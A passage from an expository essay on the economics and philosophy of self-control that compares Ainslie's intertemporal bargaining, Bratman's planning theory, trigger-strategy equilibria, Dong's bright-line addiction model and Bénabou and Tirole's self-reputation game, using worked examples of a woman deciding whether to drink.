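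The number of pretenders is also self-limiting. As more weak women abstain, abstaining does less for their confidence, but giving up the drink is just as hard, so those with the worst cravings stop finding it worthwhile. In this kind of equilibrium, what people infer from an act is also correct on average. Even if all the weak women abstained, so that they learned nothing from abstaining, drinking could still count as a sign of weakness. The woman would then abstain to avoid the bad news.

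Even if she knows why she abstained, she may later need to infer her willpower from the fact that she did. A month later, she may remember that she stayed sober more clearly than how badly she wanted the drink or what she was thinking. Wanting to look strong is also some evidence of willpower, though weaker than not being tempted. To abstain for the sake of tomorrow's confidence, she has to give up a pleasure now for a benefit later, which someone with no patience at all wouldn't do.

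### Keeping a rule without a precedent

These replies make it reasonable to fear setting a precedent. Some philosophers think a person can have good reason to keep her rule even if tonight's choice has no effect on later ones.

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) describes someone who values both a pleasant dinner and productive work afterwards. One glass of wine suits both, but a second would spoil the work, so she makes it a rule to have only one. During dinner, though, she briefly prefers to have a second glass just this once. Philosophers commonly assume that what is rational on balance depends on how a person ranks her options when she acts. On that assumption, she should drink the second glass.

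Bratman's first argument against this is about plans. Most of what people do is part of some larger plan. In *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, Bratman (2017) writes that plans settle practical questions, raise further problems about means and narrow the solutions. People couldn't rely on plans they constantly reopened, so there is a presumption in favour of carrying them out. But a present preference for something else usually overrides that presumption, and Bratman calls sticking to a plan regardless "policy worship". The dinner is different because she knows she would regret the second glass and be glad to have refused it. A person who plans identifies with how she will see things later, so knowing she would regret the glass can take away the authority that her present preference would normally have.

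Bratman's other argument is about which attitude represents where she stands. He holds that valuing something usually means having a policy of counting it as a reason when deciding what to do. Her wish for a second glass is a commitment for this one occasion, while the rule organizes her thinking and conduct over months. Bratman relies on a view of personal identity, going back to John Locke, in which such connections over time help make her one continuing person. On this view, the rule represents where she stands better than the wish does.

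Neither argument requires tonight's glass to influence any other night. This is an advantage over Ainslie's account, because many people who refuse a second glass would say that they had work to do and wouldn't mention their willpower. Ainslie replies that a person needs something to move her at the moment of temptation. Regret comes tomorrow, and she discounts it like anything else that is delayed. In the running example, she is 10 units short of wanting to abstain and halves the value of whatever happens tomorrow, so the regret would have to amount to more than 20 units on top of the benefit she loses. She might regret a ruined evening that much, but she would seldom regret one extra drink that much. Ainslie suggests that the regret Bratman has in mind might include a perceived threat to one's ability to use resolve, which would make it partly a fear of precedent.

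Bratman could reply that he is asking whether it would be rational for her to refuse the glass, not adding regret to the downsides of drinking it. Ainslie is mainly asking what could get her to refuse, so both accounts could be true. But anticipated regret is an uncertain guide even to what is rational. A miser expects to regret every purchase, and her rule about money organizes her whole life, so both of Bratman's arguments seem to support a rule that harms her. He says only that such reasoning can sometimes justify keeping a rule, and he would need to say more about when.

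Bratman also objected that nobody wants to retaliate against her own past self. Ainslie answers this by replacing retaliation with a loss of confidence.

The philosopher Richard Holton understands strength of will as the ability to keep a resolution without reconsidering it. A resolution, for him, is an intention that someone forms to withstand inclinations she expects to have. His best argument against bargaining is that temptation affects judgment as well as desire. If the woman reconsiders at dinner, she is likely to conclude that a second glass really would be best. In Ainslie's account, she reconsiders just when she is least able to do it well, and Ainslie himself describes how good people are at finding excuses.

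Ainslie regards Holton's method as a sophisticated form of suppression, close to precommitment. He compares it to Ignatius Loyola's advice to avoid imagining sinful acts. But people enjoy thinking about temptations. The woman gives up a small pleasure now if she avoids thinking about wine, so a rule against thinking about it needs enforcing as much as a rule against drinking it. Ainslie also cites the philosopher Chandra Sripada's point that such methods don't by themselves give a tempted person a motive to start using them.

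Dayan partly supports Holton's side. He argues that the calculations needed for resolve are themselves mental actions and can fail in some of the same ways as attempts at suppression. He also thinks that some forms of suppression might become habits. Ainslie replies that suppression doesn't seem to get better with practice. That is relevant, but people can do something habitually without getting better at it.

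Ainslie reports that several philosophers have proposed a compromise in which a person may reconsider only when she learns something that she hadn't foreseen and that would have undermined her original plan. The wine looking good at dinner wouldn't qualify, since she expected it to. The angel's announcement would, so on this view too, Holton's smoker could accept the cigarette without weakness of will. But the woman then has to decide whether a friend's unexpected promotion counts as new information or as an excuse, and Ainslie's account of loopholes applies again.

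Natalie Gold, a philosopher who works on decision theory, applies team reasoning to the successive selves of one person. Members of a team can ask "What should we do?" instead of "What should I do, given what the others will do?", and then each does her part in the best joint plan. In a prisoner's dilemma, two players who reason this way both keep quiet, even if they play only once. Similarly, tonight's self can ask what would be best for the person over her whole life, and abstain from drinking because that is her part in the plan. She doesn't have to fear that a drink would lead her later selves to drink too.

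Team reasoning also addresses a weakness in the bargaining account. If every self expects the others to drink, each does best by drinking, so distrust can sustain itself just as trust can. Fear of setting a precedent doesn't explain how someone gets from distrust to trust. A self who thinks as a member of the team has a reason to choose the better pattern, provided she can count on the others to think the same way.

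Ainslie's theory has an answer to that proviso. The psychologist Howard Rachlin had proposed that people become more patient when they see a choice as part of a larger pattern, much as someone would hate to change a single note of a symphony. Ainslie asks what gives the pattern its advantage and what makes a person see her choice as part of it when she would rather not. The same questions apply to Gold's account. A tempted self can stop thinking as a team member long enough to pour a drink. If she holds back because she fears the team will fall apart, she is treating the drink as a precedent after all. Ainslie says much the same of the philosopher Edward McClennen, who thought that sympathy with future selves would soften the bargaining. In Ainslie's view, McClennen's account still relies on the same enforcement mechanism as his own.

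Sympathy for a future self may nonetheless motivate some self-control without any fear of setting a precedent. Maglio and Hershfield (2021), in *Pleas for patience from the cumulative future self*, point out that bargaining among selves who choose leaves out the later self who only lives with the results. They compare this self to the recipient in a dictator game, in which one player divides a sum and the other must accept it. They cite research in which people took better care of their later self after seeing pictures of themselves made to look older. Ainslie objects that treating the later self as a single person hides the series of choices in between, but he grants that empathy with future selves may be part of what is at stake.

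The case of Monterosso's smoker can't distinguish these theories, because all of them allow her to have the cigarette. The case of Bratman's diner could, if the angel told her that she will have exactly one glass at every later dinner, whatever she does tonight. On Ainslie's account, her fear of a precedent would disappear, and she would drink the second glass unless she thought that doing so would reflect on her other resolutions. But the second glass would still ruin tonight's work, so on Bratman's account she would still expect to regret it, and on Gold's she would still see that refusing is best for her life as a whole. On Holton's account, she would need to ask whether the news undermines her reason for the resolution, and it doesn't. An experimenter could approximate this case by fixing people's later choices in advance and seeing whether they still resist a temptation that has real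 drawbacks the same evening.

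## Game theory with known preferences: threats between selves and bright lines

Suppose the woman knows exactly how strong her will is. A drink on Thursday then can't lower her confidence on Friday by revealing a weakness. It can still end the rule if each later self plans to abstain only as long as every earlier self has.

### A threat worked through

Suppose a drink gives 4 units of pleasure tonight and 6 units of discomfort tomorrow, with δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5. Tonight's self counts the discomfort as 0.5 × 0.9 × 6 = 2.7, so she gains 1.3 by drinking. She still wants her later selves to abstain, because a later drink is a net loss of 0.9 × 6 − 4 = 1.4 before she applies β.

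If her later selves ignore what she does, she drinks, and so do they. If they all instead follow a trigger strategy, they keep the rule until one of them breaks it and abandon it afterwards. A drink tonight then means she will drink every evening from tomorrow on. Seen from tonight, those later drinks reduce her payoff by 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + ...) × 1.4. The series in brackets adds up to 9, so the total is 6.3. A lapse therefore has a net payoff of 1.3 − 6.3 = −5, and she abstains.

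The threat is credible because, after a lapse, each self prefers to carry it out. She expects the later selves to drink regardless of what she does, so she compares 4 with 2.7 and drinks too. No self can gain by departing from the plan, before or after a lapse, so the plan is a subgame perfect equilibrium. Economists call the later drinking a punishment, although no self drinks in order to punish anyone.

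The threat lets people with a much lower β abstain. Without it, a person can abstain only if the harm from a single drink outweighs its benefit, which means 4 < 5.4β, or a β above 0.74. With the threat, the later drinks add 12.6β to the harm, so abstaining requires only 4 < 18β, or a β above 0.22.

Most economists who study present bias consider only Markov equilibria, in which people don't punish themselves for past lapses, so this threat is ruled out. Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin (2015), in *Poverty and Self-Control*, instead treat self-control as a system of rewards and punishments that people impose on themselves. Their *Supplement to “Poverty and Self-Control”* (2015) finds the same idea in an early example of Ainslie's, in which a person goes to bed early every night because one late night would mean ten in a row. Ainslie fully specified this person's preferences, so a late night reveals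 nothing about them. On Bernheim and his co-authors' reading, people partly contrive the link between one choice and the next, whereas Bénabou and Tirole treat it as a forecast from evidence. Bernheim and his co-authors admit that some passages in Ainslie fit Bénabou and Tirole's reading.

One objection is that people die, so the game must end. If the woman knew which evening was her last, she would drink on it whatever had happened before. The self on the evening before would have nothing to protect, and the rule would unravel back to tonight, much as the wine drinker's patience did. The 2013 working paper version of *Poverty and Self-Control* answers that all theories of endlessly repeated games face this problem, and lists several known remedies. For example, threats can survive if the chance of another round shrinks over time but never reaches zero. That seems to describe a life fairly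 well, though the threat weakens as the expected number of remaining evenings falls.

### Too many rules

With these numbers, always abstaining, always drinking, and drinking only on Saturdays are all equilibria. The woman could even sustain a rule of abstaining one evening in four, because by drinking on that evening too she would gain 1.3 but lose 1.34 from later sober evenings. One evening in five is too few, because she would then lose only 1.01.

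Laibson (1994), in *Self-Control and Saving*, found that the problem is general. He proved a folk theorem for saving by present-biased people, according to *Self-Control, Saving, and the Low Asset Trap* (Bernheim, Ray and Yeltekin, 1999). Folk theorems show that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes by threatening one another with bad ones. If utility has no lower limit, a present-biased saver can sustain any feasible pattern of consumption. Without present bias, the same game has only one equilibrium, the ordinary optimal plan.

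The most extreme of these results depend on threats to consume almost nothing. In the 2013 paper, Bernheim and colleagues call such punishments contrived and exclude them by assuming that a person always consumes at least a small fraction of her wealth. That removes the strangest equilibria but leaves many others. Considering only smooth strategies doesn't single out one equilibrium either. Ekeland and Lazrak study such strategies in continuous time in *Being serious about non-commitment* (2006), and suggest that non-constant discounting leaves the level at which a saver eventually settles undetermined.

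So the theory explains how a rule could hold, but not which rule a person will have. That must be determined by something outside the game, and Bernheim and his co-authors point to trial and error and to imitation. In the supplement they cite a classic experiment by Albert Bandura and Carol Kupers, in which children closely copied the standards another person used for self-reward, and copied adults more than other children. These are sensible suggestions, but they leave much of the explanation of why one person abstains and another drinks outside the theory.

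### Forgiving a lapse

Under the trigger strategy, the woman must drink forever once she has drunk on Thursday. On Friday, she values that at −5, whereas she would get 0 if all her selves went back to abstaining immediately. She would therefore rather forgive the lapse, and so would every later self. But if Thursday's self expects Friday's to forgive her, the only bad consequence of her drink is its hangover. She drinks, gains 1.3, and does the same the next week, again expecting forgiveness.

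Game theorists call this the problem of renegotiation. It is worse within one person than between two, because the woman can cancel the punishment without anyone else's consent. A shorter punishment gives her less reason to cancel it, but it also deters less. The table shows what happens if she drinks for a fixed number of evenings after a lapse and then returns to the rule.

| Evenings of drinking after a lapse | What the lapse is worth to the self who lapses | What the punishment is worth to the first self who carries it out |
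|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.3 | no punishment |
| 1 | 0.67 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | −0.41 | 0.10 |
| 4 | −0.87 | −0.41 |
| Endless | −5.0 | −5.0 |

One or two evenings are too few to deter her. With four or more, Friday's self would prefer to abstain at once. Three evenings deter the lapse and still leave Friday's self slightly better off than if sobriety resumed immediately, because she gets a drink tonight and the rest of the harm comes later. But a craving that raised tonight's pleasure from 4 to 4.5 would defeat this shorter threat, while the endless threat would hold until the pleasure reached 9.

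Even a three-evening punishment is not secure, because Friday's self would do better still by drinking that night and returning to the rule on Saturday, which is worth 1.3 to her. This is the familiar promise of one more night and then a fresh start, and it would cut the punishment to a single evening, which is too short.

Ainslie had noticed the difficulty in 1975. Bernheim and colleagues retell his example of a man who must shine his shoes before breakfast or give up shining them. One morning he oversleeps and wants to skip both the chore and the punishment. Ainslie suggested that he might skip breakfast, which keeps to the letter of the rule. The man may also change the rule, but not just before he is next due to shine his shoes. If he calls off a bet with himself at that moment, he may feel that he has lost it and will then find it harder to believe in other bets of the same kind.

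Ainslie's answer gives a person a reason not to forgive a lapse, since forgiving it is also a breach that later selves will remember. But if she can forgive her drinking, she can presumably forgive herself for having forgiven it. The answer works only if she regards each change to the rule as a test case, as she does each drink.

### One binge, then back on the wagon

Bernheim and his co-authors look for punishments that a person would have little desire to cancel. They study someone with quasi-hyperbolic preferences who divides her wealth between spending and saving each period, earns a fixed return on her savings, and can't borrow beyond a limit. Her personal rule is a path of saving, and if she overspends, she moves to a worse path.

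They prove that the worst credible punishment for a lapse is for her to spend as much as she credibly can in one period and then return to the best path available, or very close to it. The binge comes first because two selves value it differently. The self who is thinking of lapsing sees both the binge and its aftermath in her future, so she gives the binge no special weight and it looks like a waste. The self who carries it out gets immediate pleasure and expects later selves to behave, so she has a good reason to go along with the punishment.

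The binge must end quickly, because Friday's self would want to cancel any later part of it. In *Addiction and Bright-line Rules*, Dong (2025) describes the published result as a binge of at most two periods. According to the supplement, one period is enough if returns on savings are slightly random, or if the saver can place a small bet with somebody else. The drinker in the table needed three periods because she could only drink or abstain, whereas a saver can choose how much to spend.

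These threats work better for people who have something to lose. The 1999 paper computed the equilibria numerically and found a level of wealth below which the best and worst equilibria were the same. A saver below that level faces the same future whether or not she breaks a rule, so no threat can deter her, and she spends down to her borrowing limit. Above it, the two equilibria differ and she can keep a rule. The later paper proves that when present bias is neither too mild nor too severe, there is always a level of wealth below which no rule can stop a person from running down her savings, and a higher level above which some rule lets her accumulate without limit. In Ainslie's theory, a drinker with no confidence left is in a similar position to the poor saver.

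In this model, easier credit lets a person ruin herself more thoroughly, which strengthens the threat and lowers the wealth she needs to start saving. Those who still fail end up deeper in debt. Someone whose rule is working may also refuse to lock her savings away, even though she wants to save, because the lock would make a lapse less damaging and so weaken the rule. Bernheim and colleagues therefore recommend accounts that lock up a poor saver's money only until she reaches a target.

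A brief binge is plausible as an account of saving but less convincing for addiction, where a lapse can lead to months of drinking. Dong's model makes the consequences of a lapse permanent without relying on a threat that ignores present payoffs.

### Drinking that leaves a trace

In Dong's model, what a person consumed in the past changes what she wants now. Each period she has a fixed income, which she divides between an addictive good and everything else, and she can't save. Her past consumption adds up to a stock, s, which follows the rule

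s(t+1) = ρ × s(t) + a(t),

where a is this period's consumption of the addictive good and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the stock that survives to the next period. If ρ = 0.5 and she has two drinks each period, the stock settles at 4, since half of 4 plus 2 is 4. One extra drink raises it to 5. If she then goes back to two drinks, it falls to 4.5, 4.25 and so on, and the extra drink leaves almost no trace.

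A larger stock makes another drink more attractive and lowers her wellbeing at any given level of drinking. Dong takes both assumptions from the theory of rational addiction that the economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy published in 1988, and adds present bias, which the consumer knows she has.

Dong then considers only Markov equilibria, in which each self's choice depends only on the current stock. A lapse that left the stock unchanged would have no effect on later choices. Each self in effect chooses tomorrow's stock given today's, so a strategy is a curve showing tomorrow's stock for every stock today.

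A bright line, in this model, is a stock at which she stays if she is exactly there, but from which a tiny increase leads to a much higher lasting level. If she starts just below the line, her stock rises back to it and goes no further. Suppose the line is at 4. At 3.9 she drifts back to 4, so later selves disregard the small shortfall. At 4.1 she starts drinking more, and she may end up at 9. Two nearly identical stocks on either side of the line therefore lead to very different long-run levels.

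### Why a line keeps consumption down

To say when consumption is excessive, Dong needs a standard of comparison. Present bias makes a person inconsistent, but it also reduces the total weight she gives to the future, and even a consistent person who cared little for the future would drink a lot. Dong therefore imagines a consistent consumer whose discount factor, δ̂, gives the future the same total weight:

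δ̂/(1 − δ̂) = βδ/(1 − δ).

With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.5, the right side is 4.5 and δ̂ is 0.82. An excessive-consumption trap is a lasting stock above the level where this consumer would settle. Moderation is the lower stock where a consistent consumer with the full δ of 0.9 would settle. For Dong's sample utility function, moderation is 0.51 and the trap begins at 0.58.

Dong's first theorem applies to people who are patient enough about the long run. Without a bright line, such a person ends up in a trap, even if she starts with a low stock. She avoids the trap if she has a bright line and starts below it.

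To see why, consider a woman who is at a stock where she could stay, and who thinks about having one more drink. Dong shows that the drink is worth

(1 − (1 − β)δ) × γ − (1 − β)δ × m × (r − 1)

to her. Here γ is what the extra drink would be worth to the consistent consumer with discount factor δ̂, m is the pleasure of one more unit now, and r is the amount by which tomorrow's self raises the following day's stock for each extra unit she inherits. If r is below 1, the effect of the drink fades, because later selves partly undo it. The second part of the formula then favours drinking. She resists only if γ is negative, which happens only when her stock is already above the boundary of the trap. If r is above 1, later selves add to the damage instead, and she can resist at a lower stock. A bright line makes r large just above it.

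A line also can't hold inside the trap. If she stepped slightly over one there, the stock would be moving toward a still worse level, and she would prefer to go back to the line and stay. Later selves would forgive the lapse, so the threat would be empty, as in the earlier problem of forgiveness.

The second theorem gives a condition under which she would want a bright line. If past drinking increases the appeal of present drinking strongly enough, then for every equilibrium without a bright line there is another with one that is better for stocks near and above the line. "Better" means that no self is worse off and at least one is better off, each judging by her own present-biased preferences.

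The proof constructs the better equilibrium from a strategy that leads to the trap. The line goes at a stock where the woman would be equally happy to stay for ever or to follow that strategy. Her conduct above the line stays the same, while selves at or below it choose only among stocks that don't cross it. A self at the line can still take the old path, so she can't be worse off, and later selves gain from staying out of the trap. If she would prefer to stay put at every low stock, the line goes at zero, which means abstinence.

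The better equilibrium doesn't help someone well above the line, though. She behaves the same way in both equilibria and ends up in the same trap. A heavy drinker in this model can't escape by resolving to respect a line that she has already passed. Dong suggests that treatment could first bring her stock down. But a stock that loses a fixed share each period never reaches zero, so if the line is at zero, she will stay above it and climb back unless treatment removes all of the stock. In that case the model describes a lifelong teetotaller better than a recovering alcoholic, who is the person most likely to need the rule.

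The model also deals with forgiveness only in part. Dong points out that the equilibria are weakly renegotiation-proof, a standard test, because the strategy gives only one future for each stock. After a lapse, the woman has no better future within the same strategy, but she could switch to a different one. Dong also shows that very patient consumers can sustain a line anywhere within a certain range of stocks. Someone who has just slipped over one of these lines would rather stay where she is than go on to the trap, so she has a reason to draw a new line slightly higher up. In the model, she could do this repeatedly until she reaches the top of the range. A reply would have to resemble Ainslie's argument that each redrawn line makes the next less believable.

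### Why moderate limits break

Suppose the woman is at her line when an unexpected craving makes drinking more attractive for one period. She expects her later selves to follow the same strategy as before. If her line allows some drinking, even a tiny craving will make her cross it.

The reason is that she was already indifferent. When the strategy jumps at the line, a self at the line must find staying and bingeing equally good. If she preferred bingeing, she would already have crossed. If she clearly preferred staying, then a self who was very slightly over the line would prefer to return to it, and the binge that is supposed to deter the lapse wouldn't happen. So the threat is credible only if it leaves nothing to spare, and the smallest craving is enough to tip the balance. (Dong proves the same result for strategies that rise smoothly at the line, without the jump.)

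A line at zero is different because the woman can't return to it once she has had a drink. Part of the drink remains in the stock, and no later self can remove it. The threat is credible without any indifference, so she can strictly prefer abstaining, and only a large enough craving changes her mind.

Dong suggests that this could be why more than 90 per cent of addiction treatment programs in the United States are based on abstinence. It may be part of the reason, but programs could also prefer abstinence because staff can check it easily or because their founders believed in it, and the figure can't separate these explanations. The result also depends on surprise. Someone who knows that she is going to a New Year's party can drink less in the days before, or stay at home, as Dong recommends. People with moderate limits may keep such a margin, whereas the woman in the model always drinks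 more until she is exactly at her limit.

Ainslie attributed dieters' poor record to the lack of a clear boundary. In Dong's model, a moderate limit is fragile even when the boundary is perfectly clear, which is a separate reason to expect dieters to struggle.

A line can also be too strict. If people are patient enough relative to their present bias, they can sustain stocks somewhat below moderation, because the trap they fear is so bad. Dong's example is anorexia, in which a person keeps a rule about food that badly harms her health. The model also applies in reverse to good habits such as exercise and saving. A person then keeps her stock of past exercise above a line, and falling below it leads to lasting idleness.

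### Who draws no line

A bright line requires both present bias and an awareness of it. A consistent consumer can have a tipping point, where drinking a little more leads to drinking much more. Except in unusual cases, drinking a little less at that point also leads to lasting sobriety. But someone with a bright line gradually returns to drinking more after a small reduction.

A consistent person can't stay on such a line because two plans are equally good there. Her best plan is to stay near the line if she is below it and to binge if she is above it. The value of her best plan, plotted against her stock, is the higher of two crossing curves, so it bends at the line like a shallow V. A consistent person never chooses to remain at such a bend, because she can do better by moving away from it in at least one direction. The present-biased woman stays because moving would change what her later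 selves do, and she disagrees with them about how to value that.

A naive consumer does not fear what her later selves would do after a lapse, so nothing deters her from one. Dong shows that, with a quadratic utility function, her drinking responds smoothly to her stock, with no bright line, and that she drinks more than a consistent person would. O'Donoghue and Rabin's wine drinker gave in sooner because she foresaw her own weakness. In Dong's model foresight helps, because what the drinker foresees depends on what she does tonight. Dong leaves open how much foresight a person needs.

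### What an outside observer sees

While the woman keeps her rule, a list of what she drinks each evening looks like that of someone who dislikes wine. An observer who had only this list, and had never heard of temporal selves, could describe it perfectly with one fixed utility function that ranks abstaining above drinking.

The description fails after a lapse. In the trigger example, she might abstain on a hundred evenings, drink once by mistake, and then drink every evening, although the wine gives the same pleasure and the same hangover throughout. No fixed ranking of the two options can explain both the abstaining and the later drinking, unless it ranks them equally, and then it doesn't predict which she will choose. Consistent discounting can't explain the change either, because she would compare 4 with 6δ every evening, always drinking if her δ is below two-thirds and never drinking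 if it is above.

The observer could follow Becker and Murphy and let utility depend on the stock of past drinking, so that drinking once makes drinking again more attractive. A model with one consistent maximizer can then fit much history-dependent behaviour, including sudden jumps. But by Dong's result, such a model generally can't fit a bright line. If drinking returns to its previous level after a small reduction but keeps rising after a small increase, the observer has evidence against a single consistent agent.

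That evidence depends on restricting the utility function, which Dong assumes is smooth. If the observer could choose any function of drinking and the stock, he could give the woman 1 unit of utility whenever she drinks exactly what she was seen to drink at that stock, and 0 otherwise. All her observed drinking, including her bright line, would then maximize utility. If utility could depend on the whole history, the same method would also fit the trigger strategy and every other pattern of conduct. But such a function only restates what she was seen to do, so the observer can't use it to predict what she would do after a history he hasn't seen.

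Useful models fall between these extremes. Brown (2008), in *Investigating Psychology-Influenced Economic Models in Lab, Field, and Theory*, lets past choices change present bias, so that giving in to a temptation makes it more tempting next time. A person may then resist today because she will face the choice again, even if she knows which period is last, a condition under which the trigger strategy fails. She may also put off resisting because she knows she will resist later. Brown finds that suitably changing her beliefs about how she will act later can remove this procrastination, but not if the choices never end.

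An observer can learn more from her attitude to locks than from a list of her drinks. During an endless relapse, the woman in the trigger example would give up to 5 units tonight to be sure of sobriety from now on. Rational addicts would not make that trade because, as Bénabou and Tirole point out, they may be unhappy, but they would be even unhappier if somebody stopped them from consuming. Demand for locks is therefore a sign of conflict between selves. A lack of demand is harder to interpret, because on Bernheim's account a person whose rule is working may refuse a lock to protect the rule.

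Treatment can reduce the woman's stock of past drinking without erasing her memory of a lapse, which allows another comparison. If she follows a trigger strategy, she goes back to drinking when she leaves the clinic, because the lapse still counts. If her conduct depends only on her stock and her line allows some drinking, she stays below the line. Bénabou and Tirole observe that relapses are very common even after long periods of enforced abstinence, when most of the stock should have gone. People may relapse because places and other people revive the craving, or because they remember the lapse and take it as evidence of a weak will.

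## Game theory with uncertain willpower: self-reputation and the fear of a lapse

A drinker who takes an old lapse as evidence of a weak will may doubt that she can stay sober, and the doubt makes trying look pointless. She doesn't need to threaten herself with anything for this to happen. Bénabou and Tirole modeled this idea as a game in which self-reputation is a person's belief about the strength of her own willpower, based on her past acts.

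### Two weekends

The game has two periods, which we can picture as two weekend days a week apart. In the morning the woman either starts drinking or tries to stay sober. If she tries, a craving comes in the afternoon, and she either perseveres or gives up. In their lecture slides, Bénabou and Tirole apply the same choices to an academic, who can take the weekend off or start an ambitious project that she may abandon when it gets hard.

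Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

- Drinking from the morning gives a = 3 units of pleasure immediately.
- Trying and then giving up gives nothing in the morning and b = 4 units later, since half a sober day is better than none.
- Trying and persevering costs c = 4 units of craving in the afternoon and gives B = 10 units later, a net gain of 6.

Anyone judging these figures without present bias would want her to try, even if she was sure to give up. But present bias affects her twice. In the morning she multiplies everything that comes later by γ = 0.6, so 3 units of immediate pleasure count for as much as 3/0.6 = 5 later ones. In the afternoon she multiplies later benefits by β, which is 0.8 if her will is strong and 0.6 if it is weak, so the craving counts for as much as 4/0.8 = 5 later units in the first case and about 6.7 in the second.

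She knows γ, because she makes the morning's choice in a familiar state of mind. She doesn't know β, the strength of her will, and discovers it only if she tries and the craving comes.

### Why she has to forget

The model would fail if she could remember her β a week later. A weak woman who had abstained would still know she was weak, so abstaining would do nothing for her confidence, and she would give in. *Identity as Self-Image*, a review of economic research by Bénabou and Henkel (2025), makes the same point about self-signalling in general. An act can change someone's later view of herself only if she has lost some of the information she acted on.

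Bénabou and Tirole therefore assume that she can't recall her β directly and has to infer it from what she remembers doing. She never remembers a lapse that didn't happen, but she remembers a real one only with probability λ. When she forgets a lapse, she can't tell that weekend from one on which she held out.

They give two reasons for thinking that people forget their motives in this way. First, intense feelings are hard to recall once they have passed. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found that people's later judgments of painful medical procedures differed systematically from what they had reported at the time. Other researchers found similar gaps in how people remember and predict hunger, exhaustion and craving for drugs or alcohol. Second, weak-willed people would like to remember having been strong, and nobody can check their memories of a feeling, so they have grounds to distrust those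 memories. Bénabou and Tirole (2001), in *Self-Knowledge and Self-Regulation*, argue that people can distort memories of feelings most easily and memories of their own acts least easily, because acts leave more traces.

This evidence suggests that people remember their past cravings, but imprecisely. A woman who remembers that she nearly gave in has learned something about her will even though she abstained. But the example only requires her to confuse a craving that weighed 5 with one that weighed 6.7, which seems easy to do after a week.

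Bénabou and Henkel review studies in which people remembered good news about their intelligence better than bad news, and their moral acts better than their selfish ones. These studies suggest that λ, the chance of remembering a lapse, may be well below 1.

### The second weekend

Game theorists solve such a model backward from the end. Nothing follows the second weekend, so in the afternoon the woman only compares her craving with the 10 − 4 = 6 units she gains by persevering. If she is strong, the craving weighs 5 and she perseveres. If she is weak, it weighs 6.7 and she gives up.

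In the morning she doesn't know which she will do. Let x be her confidence, meaning the probability that she gives to having a strong will. Trying is then worth 6x + 4(1 − x) to her, and drinking at once is worth 5, so she tries only if x is at least 0.5. In general, the threshold x* solves

x*(B − c) + (1 − x*)b = a/γ.

Seen from a week away, even a failed attempt is worth 4 and drinking at once is worth only 3, so her earlier self would want her to try at any level of confidence. Confidence is valuable in the model because it offsets some of the morning's present bias, which gives the self in charge of the first weekend a reason to protect it.

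### The first weekend

A strong woman perseveres on the first weekend as well, since she would do so even without a reputation to protect. A weak one is 6.7 − 6 = 0.67 units short of wanting to. By giving in she risks remembering the lapse next week and not trying. Not trying would cost her 4 − 3 = 1 unit, which she discounts by δ = 0.9 because it is a week away. If p is the chance that she tries next week when she remembers no lapse, she resists the craving only if

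0.67 ≤ 0.9 × λ × p.

Suppose that she always remembers a lapse (λ = 1) and that her initial confidence is 0.3. Of a hundred such women, thirty are strong and seventy are weak, though none knows which she is. If all the weak ones resisted, nobody could learn anything from a clean record. Confidence would stay at 0.3, nobody would try on the second weekend, and the weak women would have resisted for nothing. If all the weak ones gave in, any woman with a clean record would know she was strong and would be certain to try again. A weak woman would then gain 0.9 by resisting and lose only 0.67, so she would resist, which contradicts the assumption that she gave in.

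The equilibrium lies in between. Thirty of the seventy weak women resist, or 43 per cent. Sixty women then have clean records, and half of them are strong, so their confidence is exactly at the threshold of 0.5 and they are indifferent between trying and drinking. They try 74 per cent of the time, which makes a weak woman indifferent about resisting, because 0.9 × 0.74 = 0.67. The forty who gave in know that they are weak, and none tries again.

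One can read these percentages as shares of a population in which people differ slightly in ways the model leaves out. The direction of the effect matters more than the exact values. Thirty weak women who would otherwise have given in stay sober on the first weekend to protect a false belief.

The same reasoning makes the woman more willing to try at all. On the first morning, when her confidence is 0.3, trying gains her 0.2 units that weekend, because she has a fair chance of persevering even if she is weak. It gains her another 0.8 units on the second weekend, because it gives her a chance to build her confidence. She would try at any confidence above 0.15, whereas a week later she would need more than 0.5.

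In their Proposition 1, Bénabou and Tirole prove the general result. As long as the weak woman's craving, c/β, weighs less than B − b + δλ(b − a), the game has a single equilibrium. Below some level of confidence, lower than x*, the woman doesn't try at all. Above it she tries, and perseveres if she is strong. If she is weak, she perseveres for certain when her confidence is above x*. At lower levels she perseveres with a probability q that solves

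x/(x + (1 − x)[q + (1 − λ)(1 − q)]) = x*.

The left side is her confidence when she remembers no lapse. The square bracket is the share of weak women who remember no lapse, either because they resisted or because they forgot that they didn't. If confidence is low enough and forgetting common enough, the forgetful women alone bring the left side down to x* or below, so no weak woman resists.

A woman who starts with a confidence of 0.6 resists the first craving even if she is weak, because a lapse would lower her confidence below 0.5. Weak and strong women with that confidence both resist, so she learns nothing from her success. She goes into the second weekend as confident as before, tries again, and gives in that afternoon if she is weak. So more confidence produces more self-control in this model even when willpower is the same, but it only postpones a weak woman's lapse to the last occasion.

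### How good a memory she needs

Remembering lapses makes the weak woman more careful. In the table, her initial confidence stays at 0.3 while λ varies. In every row, a woman who remembers a lapse doesn't try on the second weekend.

| Chance of remembering a lapse | Weak woman resists the first craving | Tries on the second weekend if she remembers no lapse |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 43% | 74% |
| 90% | 37% | 82% |
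| 80% | 29% | 93% |
| 70% | never | always |
| 50% | doesn't try on the first weekend | doesn't try |

Below about 74 per cent, the most a woman with a weak will can lose from a lapse is less than the 0.67 units she gains by giving in, so she always gives in. Below about 57 per cent, remembering no lapse is such poor evidence of a strong will that it can't raise her confidence to 0.5. She then has nothing to gain from testing her willpower, so she starts drinking on the first morning.

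One might expect a better memory to make her better off throughout, but in this example it doesn't. Averaged over strong and weak women, and valued without present bias, the two weekends together are worth 8.7 units at any λ from 74 to 100 per cent. Weak women resist more often on the first weekend as memory improves. But women with clean records also try less often on the second, and with these numbers the two effects happen to cancel exactly. The total falls to about 8.3 when λ drops below 74 per cent, and to 5.7 when it drops below 57. Bénabou and Tirole prove only that perfect recall of lapses is better than none, and they note that the benefit needn't rise steadily in between. (Whether a woman would choose to keep a journal of her lapses is a further question.)

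### When someone else keeps her sober

Suppose strict parents or a clinic keep the woman sober on the first weekend, and she is free on the second. She knows she had no choice, so she learns nothing about her will. If her confidence was 0.3, it stays at 0.3, and she doesn't try on the second weekend. Without the control, 44 per cent of women like her would have tried.

The next table compares the two situations, with lapses always remembered and payoffs again valued without present bias.

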